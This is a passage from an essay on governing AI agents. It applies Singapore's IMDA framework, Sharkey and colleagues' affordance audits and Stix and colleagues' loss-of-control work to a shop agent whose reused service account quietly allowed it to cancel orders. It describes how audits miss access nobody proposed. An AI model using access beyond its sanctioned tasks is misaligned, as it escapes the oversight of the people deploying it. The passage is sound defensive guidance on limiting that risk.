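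Singapore's guidance would have been the most useful to the shop. In the first version of its framework, IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the minimum access its task needs. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the organisation should record each delegation. A shop that followed this advice couldn't have reused an older program's account. Somebody would have had to create a new account and decide what it should allow.

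The May 2026 version also improves the definition of an agent's action-space. IMDA now defines it as the actions the agent *can* take, which depend on its tools and the "permissions on those tools". The shop's list of three tools would no longer be enough. However, the definition still doesn't mention effects through other programs, such as the warehouse sending goods. The new version also recommends managing changes carefully, because a small change can have an outsized effect in a complex system.

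The framework can be hard to follow because, as IMDA acknowledges, current identity systems don't cope well with an agent that acts for several people with different permissions, or one that creates further agents. IMDA also advises deployers to settle security and performance duties in their contracts with suppliers. If a product lacks features such as narrowly limited keys and logs of tool calls, deployers should consider another product or give the agent a smaller task. A small shop with little power to negotiate can still limit the agent's task.

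Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company in Singapore may therefore be liable for damage caused by a capability it didn't know its agent had, even if it was not required to look for it.

### Audits of new affordances

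Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning, and tests. The changes they list are new tools and interfaces, new scaffolding, changes to guardrails, training on live data, and wider distribution of the system. They also recommend a new audit when a system's prompts or the databases it retrieves text from change.

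Deployment audits check whether people are deliberately giving a system too much access, while security audits look for access that it has by accident. A deployment audit of the shop agent might have approved the three tools and stopped there, but a security audit should have included the service account.

The list of changes is too broad for an ordinary deployer to apply literally. Every edit to the shop's help pages would require an audit, because it changes a database from which the agent retrieves text. At ten edits a week and an hour per audit, this would take 520 hours a year, or nearly a third of a full-time job. If the shop audited only changes to tools, credentials, network connections and approval steps, and made one such change a month, the audits would take 12 days a year even at a full day each.

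Sharkey and colleagues wrote mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, and they openly put safety ahead of cost. They want the amount of auditing to depend on a system's capabilities and affordances, so a routine edit might need only an automatic check. For the shop, a change should count if it lets the agent reach a program, a person or data that it couldn't reach before, raises a limit, or removes a check. Adding an email tool would count, but correcting a spelling on a help page wouldn't.

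Even with a sensible threshold, an audit of proposed changes will miss affordances that nobody proposes. The warehouse staff could give the agent a new affordance by reprogramming their software to act on order comments, perhaps without knowing that the agent can write them. The shop would still need its regular checks, or a rule that anyone who changes a program connected to the order database must tell the agent's owner.

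Sharkey and colleagues don't specify who should do the auditing, but they generally favour both internal and external auditors. External auditors make sense for a provider about to release a powerful model, since the public bears much of the risk and the provider has an interest in a favourable result. For the shop's email tool, an audit by a colleague who didn't install it would probably be enough.

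### Limits on affordances and permissions

In their work on loss of control, Stix and colleagues focus on where an organisation uses a system and what affordances and permissions the system has. They chose these factors because researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. The choice also suits deployers, who can change all three without examining the model.

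They recommend that the deployer first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure or the military, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The deployer should then ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider every action it could enable, and restrict permissions to the minimum.

If the managers had gone through the service account's permissions in this way, they would have noticed the right to cancel orders, because none of the agent's three tasks requires it. But if they had started from the list of tools, they would have asked only about order lookup, refunds and help pages, and found all three necessary. The method works only if somebody first finds out what access the system actually has.

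A deployer can't realistically consider every action available to a tool that runs any Python program, so the deployer has to restrict the machine and its connections instead.

Reviewing permissions takes some staff time, but the larger drawback may be that the agent becomes less useful. A coding agent that needs approval to open each file will save its user little work. Stix and colleagues ask deployers to weigh the benefits of broader permissions against the risks of less human oversight, and the deployer is in the best position to judge what the extra work is worth. Removing the shop agent's right to cancel orders is an easy choice, because the shop doesn't use it. If the managers later want to let customers cancel through the agent, they can add a tool that cancels only the logged-in customer's own unshipped orders, and test it before it goes live.
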